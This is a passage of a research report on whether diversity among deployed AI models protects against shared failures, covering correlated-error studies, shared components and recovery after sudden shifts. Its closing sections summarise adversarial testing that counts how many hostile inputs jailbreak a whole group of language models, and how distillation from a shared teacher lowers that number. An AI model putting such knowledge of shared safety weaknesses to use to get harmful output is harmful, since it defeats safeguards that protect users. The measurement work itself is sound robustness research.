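where p₀ is the working model's share at the moment of the shift. Suppose s is 0.2 per week, an invented value. The ratio of working to failing deployments then grows by about 22% a week. A working model that starts with 1% of use needs about 23 weeks to reach 50%, but one that starts with 10% needs only 11.

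| Working model's initial share | Weeks to reach 50% if s = 0.5 | If s = 0.2 | If s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 23 | 92 |
| 10% | 4 | 11 | 44 |
| 30% | 2 | 4 | 17 |

Lo and Zhao call the extra delay for a rare type the "seed penalty". In their model of natural selection, the delay grows without limit as the type's initial share approaches zero, and adaptation is impossible if the share is zero. This is an argument for keeping alternative models in substantial use, since the other hospitals have very little to copy if only one uses an unusual model.

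The argument depends on users learning from one another which model works. Suppose instead that a regulator tells every hospital on the first day, and each hospital with a failing model then switches at a rate of 0.2 per week. The equation becomes dp/dt = s(1 − p), and the working model's share reaches 50% in 3.4 weeks if it starts at 1% and in 2.9 weeks if it starts at 10%. The initial share makes little difference, as long as at least one model works and its supplier can serve everybody. Good public information about which models are failing could therefore replace much of the benefit of having a large minority on a different model.

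Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest model families on Hugging Face grew along S-shaped curves, the shape that the equation with p(1 − p) produces. But they counted newly published descendants, not users leaving a failing model, and many other processes produce the same shape.

Switching would probably be slower in practice than these figures suggest, partly because of contracts. Suppose 90% of hospitals use a failing model under annual contracts that expire evenly over the year. Even if each hospital switches on the day its contract ends, the working model takes 23 weeks to rise from 10% to 50% of use, about twice as long as in the example without contracts. A hospital also has to connect the new model to its records, test it and train its staff. The supplier may need more capacity too, because going from 1% to 50% of the market means serving 50 times as many customers. These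 obstacles lower s or limit how high p can go.

### Switching as a learning rule

Computer scientists use a similar process, called the multiplicative weights algorithm, to decide how much to trust each of several experts. As Papadimitriou (2014) presents it, the algorithm starts with equal weights. After each round, it multiplies each expert's weight by 1 + εG, where G is the expert's gain in that round and ε controls how quickly the weights change, and then rescales the weights to sum to one. In the long run, the algorithm does about as well as the best single expert.

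Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithms, games, and evolution*, proved that natural selection in a sexually reproducing species takes this form when selection is weak. In their theorem, the genes are players in a repeated game, the variants of each gene are its strategies, and all players receive the same payoff, the organism's fitness. A variant's frequency corresponds to the weight on that strategy.

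Competition between whole models is simpler because it need not involve anything like sex. *Making the most of potential* shows that as ε becomes very large, the rule turns into the replicator equation, the usual description of selection among competing types. When ε is small, two models with gains G₁ and G₂ approximately follow the switching equation, with s ≈ ε(G₁ − G₂). If a working model has a gain of 0.9, a failing one has a gain of 0.4, and ε is 0.1 per week, s is about 0.05. A model with a 1% share would need almost two years to reach 50%, according to the earlier table.

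The mathematical link is useful because it separates s into the difference in performance and the speed at which users respond to it. It does not show that selection will find a good model. The algorithm's guarantee is relative to the best expert available, so it offers no protection if every model fails. The algorithm also needs every expert's results from every round, whereas a hospital normally sees only its own model's results. *Game changing mutation* points out that Chastain and colleagues, in their evolutionary theorem, did not prove that the process converges or that fitness always increases.

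### Repairs that engineers aim and suppliers distribute

The formula's mutation rate μ describes changes that arise by chance. In 1943, Luria and Delbrück tested whether bacterial mutations occur independently of the stress that makes them useful. They grew many separate populations, exposed each to a lethal stress on its own dish and counted the resistant colonies. If the stress caused the mutations, the counts should have been similar across dishes. Instead, they varied enormously, as expected if mutations had arisen at random beforehand. A few populations would then have very large counts because an early mutant had time to multiply.

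Engineers instead look for the cause of a failure and try to remove it. *Differential Replication in Machine Learning* recommends reusing what a deployed model has learned to train a successor for the new conditions.

In Lo and Zhao's version of Lamarckian evolution, each generation closes a fixed fraction λ of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour for the new environment. If λ is 0.2, less than a tenth of the original gap remains after 11 generations. This is true even if no member of the population was well adapted at the start, so lacking such a member is no longer a disadvantage. AI developers can likewise produce a useful variant on purpose when the population lacks one, which is probably the strongest objection to applying the biological argument for diversity to AI.

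But the rescue model assumes that learning leads to better behaviour. When Lo and Zhao let the agents search for improvements using a faulty measure of success, more search led them to the wrong behaviour faster. Engineers who misdiagnose a failure could likewise reach the wrong repair faster by searching more, and if a single developer made all the deployed models, there would be no other developer's repair to use instead.

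Researchers disagree about how far people will keep directing AI's evolution. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct it, and compare AI development to domestication. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" settings, which humans control, from open "ecosystem" settings. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to turn this distinction into measurable thresholds. Accused of overstating how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in *Reply to Boudry* (2026). For rescue, this means the biological formula should fit an open market of self-copying agents better than it fits a hospital supplier with a repair team.

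Once a repair exists, a supplier that runs a model on its own servers can also update it for every customer at once, whereas a rescue mutant has to survive its risky early generations and then multiply. For such a model, the establishment probability, p_est, has no real counterpart, and the switching curve has no slow early part.

The number of individuals also matters much less. If twice as many hospitals use one supplier's model, the supplier doesn't get twice as many independent attempts at a repair, though the hospitals may report the problem sooner and give the supplier more reason to hurry.

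Central repair has limits. If IBM corrected the base model in the family described earlier, its 146 published descendants would not change until their developers rebuilt them or copied the correction into them. Hospitals that have tuned a model on their own patients' data may also have to tune it again. An update that reaches every copy at once can spread a new fault as fast as a repair.

### Failures that nobody sees and harm that comes first

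In natural selection, a bacterium that copes badly leaves fewer descendants whether or not anyone notices. Selection by switching works only if users can tell which models are failing. If they cannot, s is zero and a working model gains no share, however good it is. If s would be 0.2 with fully informed users but only a quarter of them can see the difference, s averages about 0.05, and a working model takes 92 weeks instead of 23 to rise from a 1% share to 50%.

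The market that charged agents for length illustrates how a failure can go unseen. It did not penalize wrong answers, so accuracy collapsed even though the surviving agents were successful by the market's standard. Buyers who judge a clinical model by its price and speed might likewise favor models that do well on those measures but are inaccurate.

Harm can also occur before anybody switches, and the rescue formula ignores it. A population that shrinks by 95% and then recovers counts as rescued. For AI, the losses along the way may be most of what matters. Under the equation with p(1 − p), adding up the share of deployments that still use the failing model, week by week, gives the average time that each deployment spends on it:

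average time = (1/s) · ln(1/p₀)

When s is 0.2, this comes to 23 weeks if the working model starts with 1% of use, 11.5 weeks if it starts with 10%, and 3.5 weeks if it starts with 50%. Across a hundred hospitals, the first figure amounts to 2,300 hospital-weeks of bad triage. Any deaths that result are irreversible, unlike a wrongly refused loan application, which a bank can reconsider.

Starting with 10% instead of 1% halves the time spent on the failing model, and so does doubling s. Which change is easier depends on the task, but a higher s can help only after users discover the failure, while hospitals that already have a working model are protected from the first day.

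## Standing variation: do today's models already fail differently?

When conditions change suddenly, operators can't immediately patch their models or switch suppliers, so any protection at first has to come from differences the deployed models already have. Researchers have looked for such differences by giving many models the same questions and comparing their mistakes.

### Response diversity and insurance

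Ecologists use the term "response diversity" for variation in how components that do the same job react to the same disturbance. Two sepsis models have response diversity if a new disease misleads only one of them. Tieman and Markou distinguish this from functional diversity, which is variation in the jobs themselves. A sepsis model and a billing model have only functional diversity.

Models can differ in visible ways and still fail on the same cases. Two hospitals may buy from different brands that license the same underlying model. Two models with different architectures (the internal layout of their networks) may have learned the same misleading pattern from similar data. They may word their answers differently but recommend the same wrong treatment. Even when two models differ in skill, the weaker one may fail on every patient the stronger one gets wrong, and on others too.

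The insurance hypothesis, which Yachi and Loreau formalized mathematically in 1999, explains why response diversity helps. In a hypothetical meadow, one grass grown alone would yield 10 units in a wet year and 2 in a dry year, and a second grass would do the reverse. If each covers half the meadow, the total is 6 every year. When wet and dry years are equally common, this equals the average yield of either grass alone, but without the bad years. Yachi and Loreau call this a buffering effect. They also describe a performance-enhancing effect, which raises the average when the better-suited species contributes most of the growth. In the meadow, the yield would approach 10 if whichever grass suited the year could spread into the other's space. If both grasses did well in wet years and badly in dry ones, neither effect would occur, however different the plants looked. In the five-hospital example,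 independent models provided only the buffering effect, because the better ones did not take over more of the work.

Reusch and colleagues (2005) tested the idea within a single species, which is closer to broadly similar AI models. They planted plots of eelgrass, a shallow-water flowering plant, with one, three or six genotypes. The 2003 European heat wave then brought the water close to lethal temperatures. Plots with more genotypes grew more densely and produced more biomass. Because the researchers chose each plot's diversity, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of natural populations, such as the one in which heavily disturbed seagrass was less diverse but more resilient.

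The eelgrass result is an imperfect precedent, though. The benefit arose because the genotypes complemented one another, growing better together than their performance alone would predict, and not because one tough genotype took over. Models at separate hospitals don't complement one another this way unless somebody combines their outputs.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues made the largest comparison of language models' mistakes, using results from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's HELM. For every pair of models, they calculated how often the two chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

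| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Answer choices per question | Mostly 10 | 4 |
| Same wrong answer when both were wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs that agreed more than expected | 100% | 97.5% |
| Increase if both models had the same developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if both had the same architecture | 7.6 points | No data |
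| Increase if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5 points | 13.5 points |

The increases come from regressions that hold the other listed characteristics constant. On HELM, accuracy mattered much more than the developer. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. A hospital that bought both models would have had almost no response diversity on those questions, despite using two brands.

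This measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not show how often they fail together, which is important for buffering. If two models misjudge a patient in different ways, both have still failed that patient. The other regressions by Kim and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often both models fail. Two average models from different companies would both fail on about 16% of HELM questions, compared with 8% if their failures were independent. On the Hugging Face questions, the figures are about 41% and 29%.

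By the same rough calculation, when one of two average HELM models failed, the other was right about 43% of the time. If their failures had been independent, that figure would have been 71%. So the models have some response diversity, but much less than you would expect from the number of models.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and compared the ratings with human ones for a quarter of the combinations. The differences between the models' ratings and the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. (A correlation of 0 would mean that one model's errors gave no hint of the other's, and 1 that they rose and fell in perfect step.)

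In a simulated job market, each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 employers had ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have received no interviews. When the employers used different language models, about 20% received none.

That gap overstates the problem, because some of the résumés were presumably a poor fit for the job, and good models should agree to reject those. Random rankings exclude almost nobody only because they ignore merit. If all 20 employers had used one model for the same job, they would all have invited the same quarter of applicants and excluded the other 75%. The mixture of models, though only partly independent, gave most of that 75% at least one invitation.

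### Better models, more similar mistakes

Accurate models are bound to agree often, because they are both usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure how far agreement exceeds what accuracy alone would produce. They start from an older measure called error consistency:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which the two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance. Two models with 90% accuracy would match on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If they match on 91%, k is 0.5, halfway between independence and a perfect match.

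Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as a match, whereas CAPA, a measure developed by Goel and colleagues, counts them as a disagreement. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to every option. If one model favours the first of two options by 51% to 49% and another favours the second by the same margin, their top answers differ but their probabilities are nearly identical, and CAPA reflects that similarity.

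Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary check suggested that switching to an unusual architecture, Mamba, might not be enough to make mistakes more varied.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models asked to judge which of two responses to a prompt was better. On 400 pairs of responses, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each agreed with reference labels 91–93% of the time, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. For five small models with downloadable weights, accuracy averaged 66% and the correlation was only 0.20.

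Any two of the three leading models erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Their error rates were about 8%, so when one model in a pair was wrong, the other was wrong too in roughly 60% of cases. Using models from different companies made little difference. In a larger group that included three of Google's Gemini models, errors correlated at 0.42 between companies and 0.40 within the Gemini family.

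The leading models shared far fewer errors with the small ones, with a correlation of just 0.07. But a low correlation is useful only if the other model is also good at the task. The models were choosing between two responses, and the figures imply that a small model was right in only slightly more than half the cases that a leading model got wrong. Random guessing would be right in half of them, and its errors would be uncorrelated with any model's. These results therefore don't support keeping a small model as a hospital's backup.

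### Hard questions and faulty answer keys

Two models can fail on the same question without being alike. Most models will get a very hard question wrong, and many will choose the same wrong option if it is especially tempting. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for this, since they calculate its chance level by assuming that models pick evenly among the wrong answers. CAPA relies on the same assumption, but Goel and colleagues checked whether harder questions produced more similar answers and found only a slight increase.

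In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed both leaderboards with a method from educational testing. The method estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, uses them to predict how often each model should be right, and counts only agreement beyond what those predictions imply as excess. Once they included difficulty, the excess shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

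This suggests that the models don't fail alike, but the method can miss shared failures because it estimates how hard each question is from the models' own results. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed to have little excess correlation, because the method classified the questions they all failed as hard. The correlation appeared when the researchers added other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions. If every available model had the same weakness, the method could not distinguish it from a hard question.

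If every model misjudges a patient's case on the first day of an epidemic, no hospital will triage that patient well, whatever the reason for the error. But the reason affects what to do next. If the symptoms contain too little information, no other model will help and doctors need a new test. If today's models share a weakness, a model without it could still protect people.

Faulty answer keys are a more awkward problem, because good models that give the right answer are marked wrong and appear to share a mistake. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes a manual check of models' errors on well-known benchmarks. On most of them, wrong labels or bad questions caused most of the apparent errors, and on one they caused 93%. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists MMLU-Pro among the benchmarks whose faulty keys later benchmarks have inherited.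 MMLU-Pro is the source of the Hugging Face questions and one of Goel and colleagues' two benchmarks.

Faulty answer keys can also create a false link between accuracy and shared mistakes. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-choice questions, and the key is wrong on 30 of them. Two models make independent errors and choose evenly among the wrong options.

| Questions each model truly answers correctly | Same answer when the key marks both wrong |
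|---|---|
| 60% | 36% |
| 95% | 89% |

The better models make so few real mistakes that the 30 faulty questions dominate the comparison. Some of the rise in similarity that Kim, Goel and their colleagues found could therefore come from faulty questions like these. They probably don't fully explain Kim and colleagues' results, because most of the models were well short of 95% accuracy. Kim and colleagues' résumé ratings followed the same trend but cannot settle the matter, because human ratings served as the answer key and any mistakes in them would also look like errors that the models shared.

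The newer judging results are more exposed to errors in the reference labels. If 4% of the labels were wrong and two judges made independent errors on 4% of pairs, their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues tested for bad labels by flipping up to 10% of them at random, which raised the average correlation only from 0.21 to 0.23. But they report this for the small models, whose many real errors would hide the effect. On a second dataset, about safety, the three leading models disagreed with the labels 29% of the time and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. A few faulty labels could not explain that. The models share either a real weakness there or a view of safety that differs from the labellers'.

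Results on other tasks partly test these explanations. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studies rough numerical estimates, where a model can miss by a little or a lot. Across four datasets, the correlations between different models' errors ranged from 0.41 to 0.83. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answer key as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

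Forecasting questions don't need an answer key, because events settle them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. Part of the correlation comes from surprising events. If three forecasters independently give an event a 10% chance and it happens, all three miss by the same amount in the same direction. Human forecasters face surprises too, so the gap suggests that the models' errors have other causes in common, although the human figures come from different questions.

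Weak models can also agree by accident because they favour the same answer letter when guessing. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the answer options for 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the strongest shared pattern followed the letter rather than the question, but it depended on one very small model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) accounts for such habits by shuffling each model's own wrong answers to estimate how often models would agree by chance. However, it compares GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on only 46 hard science questions, too few to support firm conclusions. Guessing habits probably don't explain why similarity rises with accuracy, since better models have less need to guess.

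### Similar meaning and similar mistakes

Multiple-choice tests capture a small part of what language models do. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Most of the metaphors compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

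These scores are less striking than they sound. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. When they selected pairs of responses that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was still about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of pairs of responses to the same request scored above 0.8, so these shared features don't explain all of the similarity. Human answers might be just as similar, but nobody has collected a matching set to compare.

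For protection against failure, the more important question is whether models that express different meanings also make different mistakes. Tieman and Markou tested this with 38 models (703 pairs). They compared two measures of how different the models in a pair are, one based on meaning and the other on file compression.

The compression method uses the fact that a program such as a zip utility saves space by exploiting patterns. If two texts have patterns in common, compressing them together takes less space than compressing them separately. With C for compressed size, the distance between texts x and y is

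NCD = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

Suppose two texts each compress to 500 bytes. If they also take up 500 bytes when compressed together, the second adds nothing new and the distance is 0. If they take up 1,000, they share no patterns the compressor can use and the distance is 1. At 850 bytes, the distance is 0.7.

Tieman and Markou collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and calculated these distances. They then scrambled the order of the bytes in every response, which destroys the sequence but keeps the mix of characters, and calculated the distances again. For each request, they used the scrambled distances to predict the original ones and kept only the difference between the original and predicted distances. This difference reflects how models arrange text, not which characters they use. The correction was essential because without it,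 pairs that were further apart shared slightly more failures.

To measure failure, the researchers gave the same models ten benchmarks unrelated to the open-ended requests, with five attempts at each question. Among all pairings of two models' attempts in which at least one was wrong, they counted the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. The agreement they expected by chance depends partly on how often the other 36 models give the same wrong answers. This accounts for tempting options and for many errors in the answer keys, since other models will choose the same option or give the same correct answer that is marked wrong. It accounts less well for difficulty, because it assumes that the two models' errors are spread across questions independently.

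Tieman and Markou's main result is a partial rank correlation between a pair's compression distance and its excess shared failure, controlling for the pair's accuracy and difference in meaning. The correlation averaged −0.216 over the ten benchmarks, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122, so pairs that arranged text more differently tended to share fewer failures. The estimate was negative on all ten benchmarks but clearly different from zero on only four.

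Difference in meaning alone had almost no correlation with shared failure after adjusting for accuracy (−0.019, with an interval from −0.108 to 0.070). A buyer who picked the two models whose answers seemed least alike in meaning would have had no particular reason to expect them to fail on different questions.

The compression result is encouraging but modest. Compression distance accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in the rankings (−0.216 squared is about 0.05). Excess shared failure, measured from 0 (chance) to 1 (the maximum), fell from 0.167 among the fifth of pairs with the smallest compression distances to 0.086 among the fifth with the largest. Even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict. Tieman and Markou have not tested whether a group of models chosen this way is more reliable.

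### Ordinary tests and sudden change

All these studies measured failure on ordinary tests, and none introduced a sudden change in the inputs. This is a serious limit because response diversity exists only in relation to a particular disturbance. Models that make different mistakes on exam questions might all misjudge the same deceptively mild symptoms of a new disease, while models that share exam mistakes might respond to it quite differently. Similarly, a rescue mutation can have no measurable effect until the bacteria are exposed to the antibiotic. Reusch and colleagues learned how their eelgrass plots coped with heat because a heat wave came. Counting the genotypes in each plot during a cool summer would not have shown them which plots would do best in hot water.

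## Shared components: why models built alike fail together

A hospital can't test its models on a disease that doesn't exist yet, but it can ask how developers built them. If models fail together because they share components, knowing which models share them would help the hospital predict which ones are likely to fail at the same time when a new disease appears.

### How models come to share a flaw

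Training data is one source of shared flaws. If the medical writing on the internet describes an illness as mild, models from every developer that trains on it will probably treat the illness as mild. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found strongly correlated forecasting errors in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It suggests shared training data as a likely cause, since all the major language models learn from large parts of the public internet.

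Models may also share a base model, the model a developer starts from when fine-tuning. If two hospital products share a base model, fine-tuning them on discharge notes won't necessarily fill the gaps in its knowledge.

Similar post-training can make even separately built models more alike. Post-training is the stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, often by rewarding responses that people rate highly. If raters at every company preferred reassuring answers, every company's model might learn to reassure patients who should be seen first.

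Distillation can carry a flaw from one company's model into another's. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into versions of Qwen and Llama, which other companies had built. They also found that members of the public had trained open models from five developers on outputs attributed to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

Finally, applications that use the same hosted model can all be affected when its provider replaces the model or the system running it malfunctions. InfoQ (2025) reported that three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded the output of Anthropic's Claude models in August and early September 2025. Customers could not have foreseen these bugs by studying how Anthropic trained the models.

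These routes overlap, so their effects are hard to separate. For example, two products with the same base model also share its training data and often its provider.

### The component-sharing hypothesis

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed what they call the component-sharing hypothesis. It predicts that if deployed systems share components, such as training data or a foundation model, more people will get a bad outcome from every system they deal with. They also carried out the first test of it. (Kim and colleagues' comparison of leaderboard models was partly a later, larger test.)

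Their measure compares how often all the models fail the same person with how often this would happen if the models failed independently:

H = (share of people whom every model fails) / (product of the models' failure rates)

H is 1 when joint failures are as common as chance would produce, and above 1 when they are more common. Suppose two models judge the same four people and each gets two wrong. If they misjudge the same two, half the people suffer a joint failure, which is twice the quarter expected by chance, so H is 2. If they misjudge different people, nobody suffers a joint failure and H is 0, even though each model is as accurate as before.

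H is most useful for comparing groups of models that are about equally accurate, because its maximum depends on their error rates. H can't exceed 2 for two models that are each wrong half the time, but it can reach 100 for two models that are each wrong 1% of the time.

To test the effect of sharing data, Bommasani and colleagues needed records that supported several predictions about each person. The largest set came from an American census survey of 3.6 million people. One model predicted whether a person had a job, another their income relative to the poverty line, and a third whether they had health insurance. Two smaller sets covered 1,000 German credit contracts and 21,790 American law students.

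In one version of the experiment, all the models for a dataset trained on data from the same people. In the other, each model trained on a separate random sample of the same size. The difference is subtle because all the samples come from one population. The experiment repeated this comparison with four types of model, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

Joint failures were generally more common when the models trained on the same people than when they trained on separate samples. Each model's error rate was nearly identical in both cases, so anyone who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference. In some settings, though, the models with separate samples had an equal or higher H. Joint failures are rare, so a few cases can change this ratio a lot.

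The two versions tended to converge as the training sets grew, because two large random samples from one population contain much the same information. Similarly, if two companies each collect a huge share of the internet to train foundation models, gathering the data separately might do little to make their models fail differently. The companies would probably need different kinds of data.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about backups because its models did different jobs. It shows that sharing data can cause the same person to get bad outcomes from both an employment model and an insurance model, but it doesn't show whether a second triage model would be right when the first is wrong.

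### Mixed results from sharing a foundation model

For foundation models, the results were less clear. Bommasani and colleagues used photographs of celebrities and trained models to recognise whether a person was wearing earrings or a necklace. They built these models in three ways:

- **From scratch.** The models learned only from the celebrity photographs.
- **By fine-tuning.** The researchers started from CLIP, an image model that OpenAI had trained on a large collection of captioned pictures, and adjusted all its weights.
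- **By probing.** They left CLIP unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output.

Models trained from scratch had the highest H, though the hypothesis predicts they should have the lowest. It predicts the highest H for probing, where the models have the most in common, and probing did produce a higher H than fine-tuning.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the models trained from scratch learned peculiarities of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's broader training kept the others from doing so. If they are right, the models trained from scratch, even without a foundation model, still shared the component that mattered most, a single narrow dataset.

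A similar test used the language model RoBERTa on four text-classification tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic. Probing again gave the highest H. Full fine-tuning gave about the same H as a method that changes less than 0.1% of the model's weights, so the number of weights two models share is a poor predictor of how often they will fail together.

The language test is weaker evidence than the image test. It included no models trained from scratch, so it can't show whether using a foundation model raises or lowers H. The four tasks also used unrelated texts, so the test could compare failure rates only for broad groups, such as texts that mention women, not for individual inputs.

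These results suggest that the five hospitals wouldn't guarantee independence by building their models in-house. If all five trained their own models on the same public set of patient records, those models might fail together more often than five products fine-tuned from the same foundation model. This extrapolates from an experiment on earrings and necklaces that used a version of CLIP with only 150 million parameters, very small by current standards.

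### Commercial systems that do the same job

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) studied competing commercial systems, which is much closer to a hospital's choice between suppliers. It used an audit of systems from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Baidu and Face++ between 2020 and 2022. The audit used eleven datasets to compare three companies' systems on each of three tasks: recognising emotions in images of faces, recognising spoken commands, and judging whether a text is positive or negative.

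The table gives five of the eleven. The last column is the product of the three systems' error rates.

| Dataset | Task | Most accurate system wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXPW | Emotions in faces | 27.2% | 18.1% | 3.6% |
| DIGIT | Spoken commands | 21.7% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
| IMDB | Positive or negative text | 13.6% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| WAIMAI | Positive or negative text | 11.0% | 6.5% | 0.3% |
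| AMNIST | Spoken commands | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.001% |

On every dataset, all three systems failed together more often than independent systems would have. Typically, when the most accurate system was wrong, both competitors were also wrong about half the time. A customer could therefore have avoided at most about half of that system's errors by switching, and only by knowing which competitor to trust.

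Toups and colleagues also examined cases where one company's system improved by at least half a percentage point from one year to the next. Of the errors the system could have corrected, 27% were on inputs that both competitors also got wrong. Only 10% of the errors it did correct were on those inputs, so most improvements went to people who already had a working alternative.

In an extreme example, the error rate of Amazon's system on the WAIMAI texts fell by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021, a net gain of 303 correct answers. The system corrected 78 errors that both competitors were also making, but it began to misjudge 78 other texts that both competitors got wrong, so the number of texts that all three systems got wrong didn't change.

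This matters for recovery after a shift, when the most valuable repair is one that works where every existing model fails. Routine improvements seem unlikely to do this. But a supplier that knew about a new disease would aim its repair at the patients its model was misjudging, and the audit does not test how well that would work.

### Shared parts or hard cases?

Toups and colleagues couldn't test whether shared components caused these joint failures, because the companies disclose too little about how they build their systems. They did test the main alternative explanation, that some inputs are simply hard.

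One set of face images came with ten human judgements for each image. The systems were more likely to fail together on images that people disagreed about, as you would expect if difficulty were responsible. But they also failed together on some images that nearly everyone judged the same way. Toups and colleagues calculated how much difficulty would have to vary to explain the results if the systems were otherwise independent. About a quarter of the inputs would have to produce errors at around 3.5 times the average rate, which they considered quite extreme.

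A second comparison, of two dermatology models and two dermatologists, more strongly supports the explanation that models fail together because some cases are hard. All four judged whether the skin lesions in 656 images were malignant, and biopsies supplied the correct answers. The dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models' did. On the images that both dermatologists judged correctly, the models failed together no more often than expected by chance.

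The results by skin colour complicate this explanation. The two models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than if their errors were independent on images of the darkest skin, and 1.5 points less often on images of the lightest. The dermatologists showed no significant difference of this kind, though they should have if the images of dark skin were harder. A shortage of dark-skinned patients in both models' training data would explain the models' pattern, but Toups and colleagues didn't test this.

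Both explanations are probably partly right.

### Counting the inputs that defeat a group

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measure shared weaknesses differently, by looking for the smallest number of distinct hostile inputs (inputs designed to make a model fail) that together defeat a given share of a group of models. To compare groups of different sizes, they divide this number by the number of models in the group.

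Suppose that each of the five hospitals' triage models can be fooled by some doctored patient record. The number of records needed to fool all five is 1 if the same record works on every model, and 5 if each model needs its own. Testing the models one at a time would give the same result in both cases, because every model can be fooled.

Finding the true minimum is impractical for large models, so the researchers use a search that adds one input at a time. The search may miss a better combination, so the true minimum could be lower than their estimate.

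They first tried the measure on three groups of 20 models that read handwritten digits.

| Diversity | What differed between the models | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Random starting weights | 98.0% |
| Medium | Also the training samples and training methods | 98.3% |
| High | Also the architecture | 99.2% |

Defeating the high-diversity group took substantially more distinct inputs than defeating either of the others. The advantage remained when the researchers allowed larger changes to the images. This supports the idea that models built differently have different weaknesses. However, the high-diversity group was also the most accurate, so some of its advantage may have come from having better models.

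The researchers then trained all 20 high-diversity models on 240,000 additional images labelled by the same teacher, which was 99.5% accurate. Afterwards, far fewer hostile inputs could defeat 85% of the group, although the models were no easier to defeat individually.

The models may have inherited the teacher's weaknesses, or they may have become more alike because they all trained on the same 240,000 images. A teacher that accurate probably labeled most images correctly, so the students would have learned nearly the same thing from human labels. A comparison group trained on the same images with human labels would have separated the two effects.

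### Language models with common teachers

The same team ran a similar experiment with language models. One group contained eight models from five developers. Another contained six models, five from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. The researchers trained every model on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and then from Claude Opus 4.6. At each stage, they estimated how many distinct hostile inputs it took to get a harmful response from every model in the group, averaged over 100 harmful requests.

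| | Eight models | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| After training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| After further training on Claude Opus 4.6's outputs | 3.8 | 1.7 |

The number fell at every stage in both groups, but mostly with the first teacher in the group of eight and the second teacher in the group of six. The researchers used only DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher for a third group, of ten small models. The number of inputs needed to defeat 85% of that group fell by 15%, while the models' average individual robustness fell by 5%. The group's robustness also began to fall earlier in training than the individual average did.

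Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that distillation from a common teacher creates shared weaknesses. They may well be right, but they compared each group only with its own earlier state. They had no control group in which the same models were trained for just as long on other data, or each with a different teacher. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a shared teacher from the effect of fine-tuning itself, which might weaken a model's safety training whatever the data.

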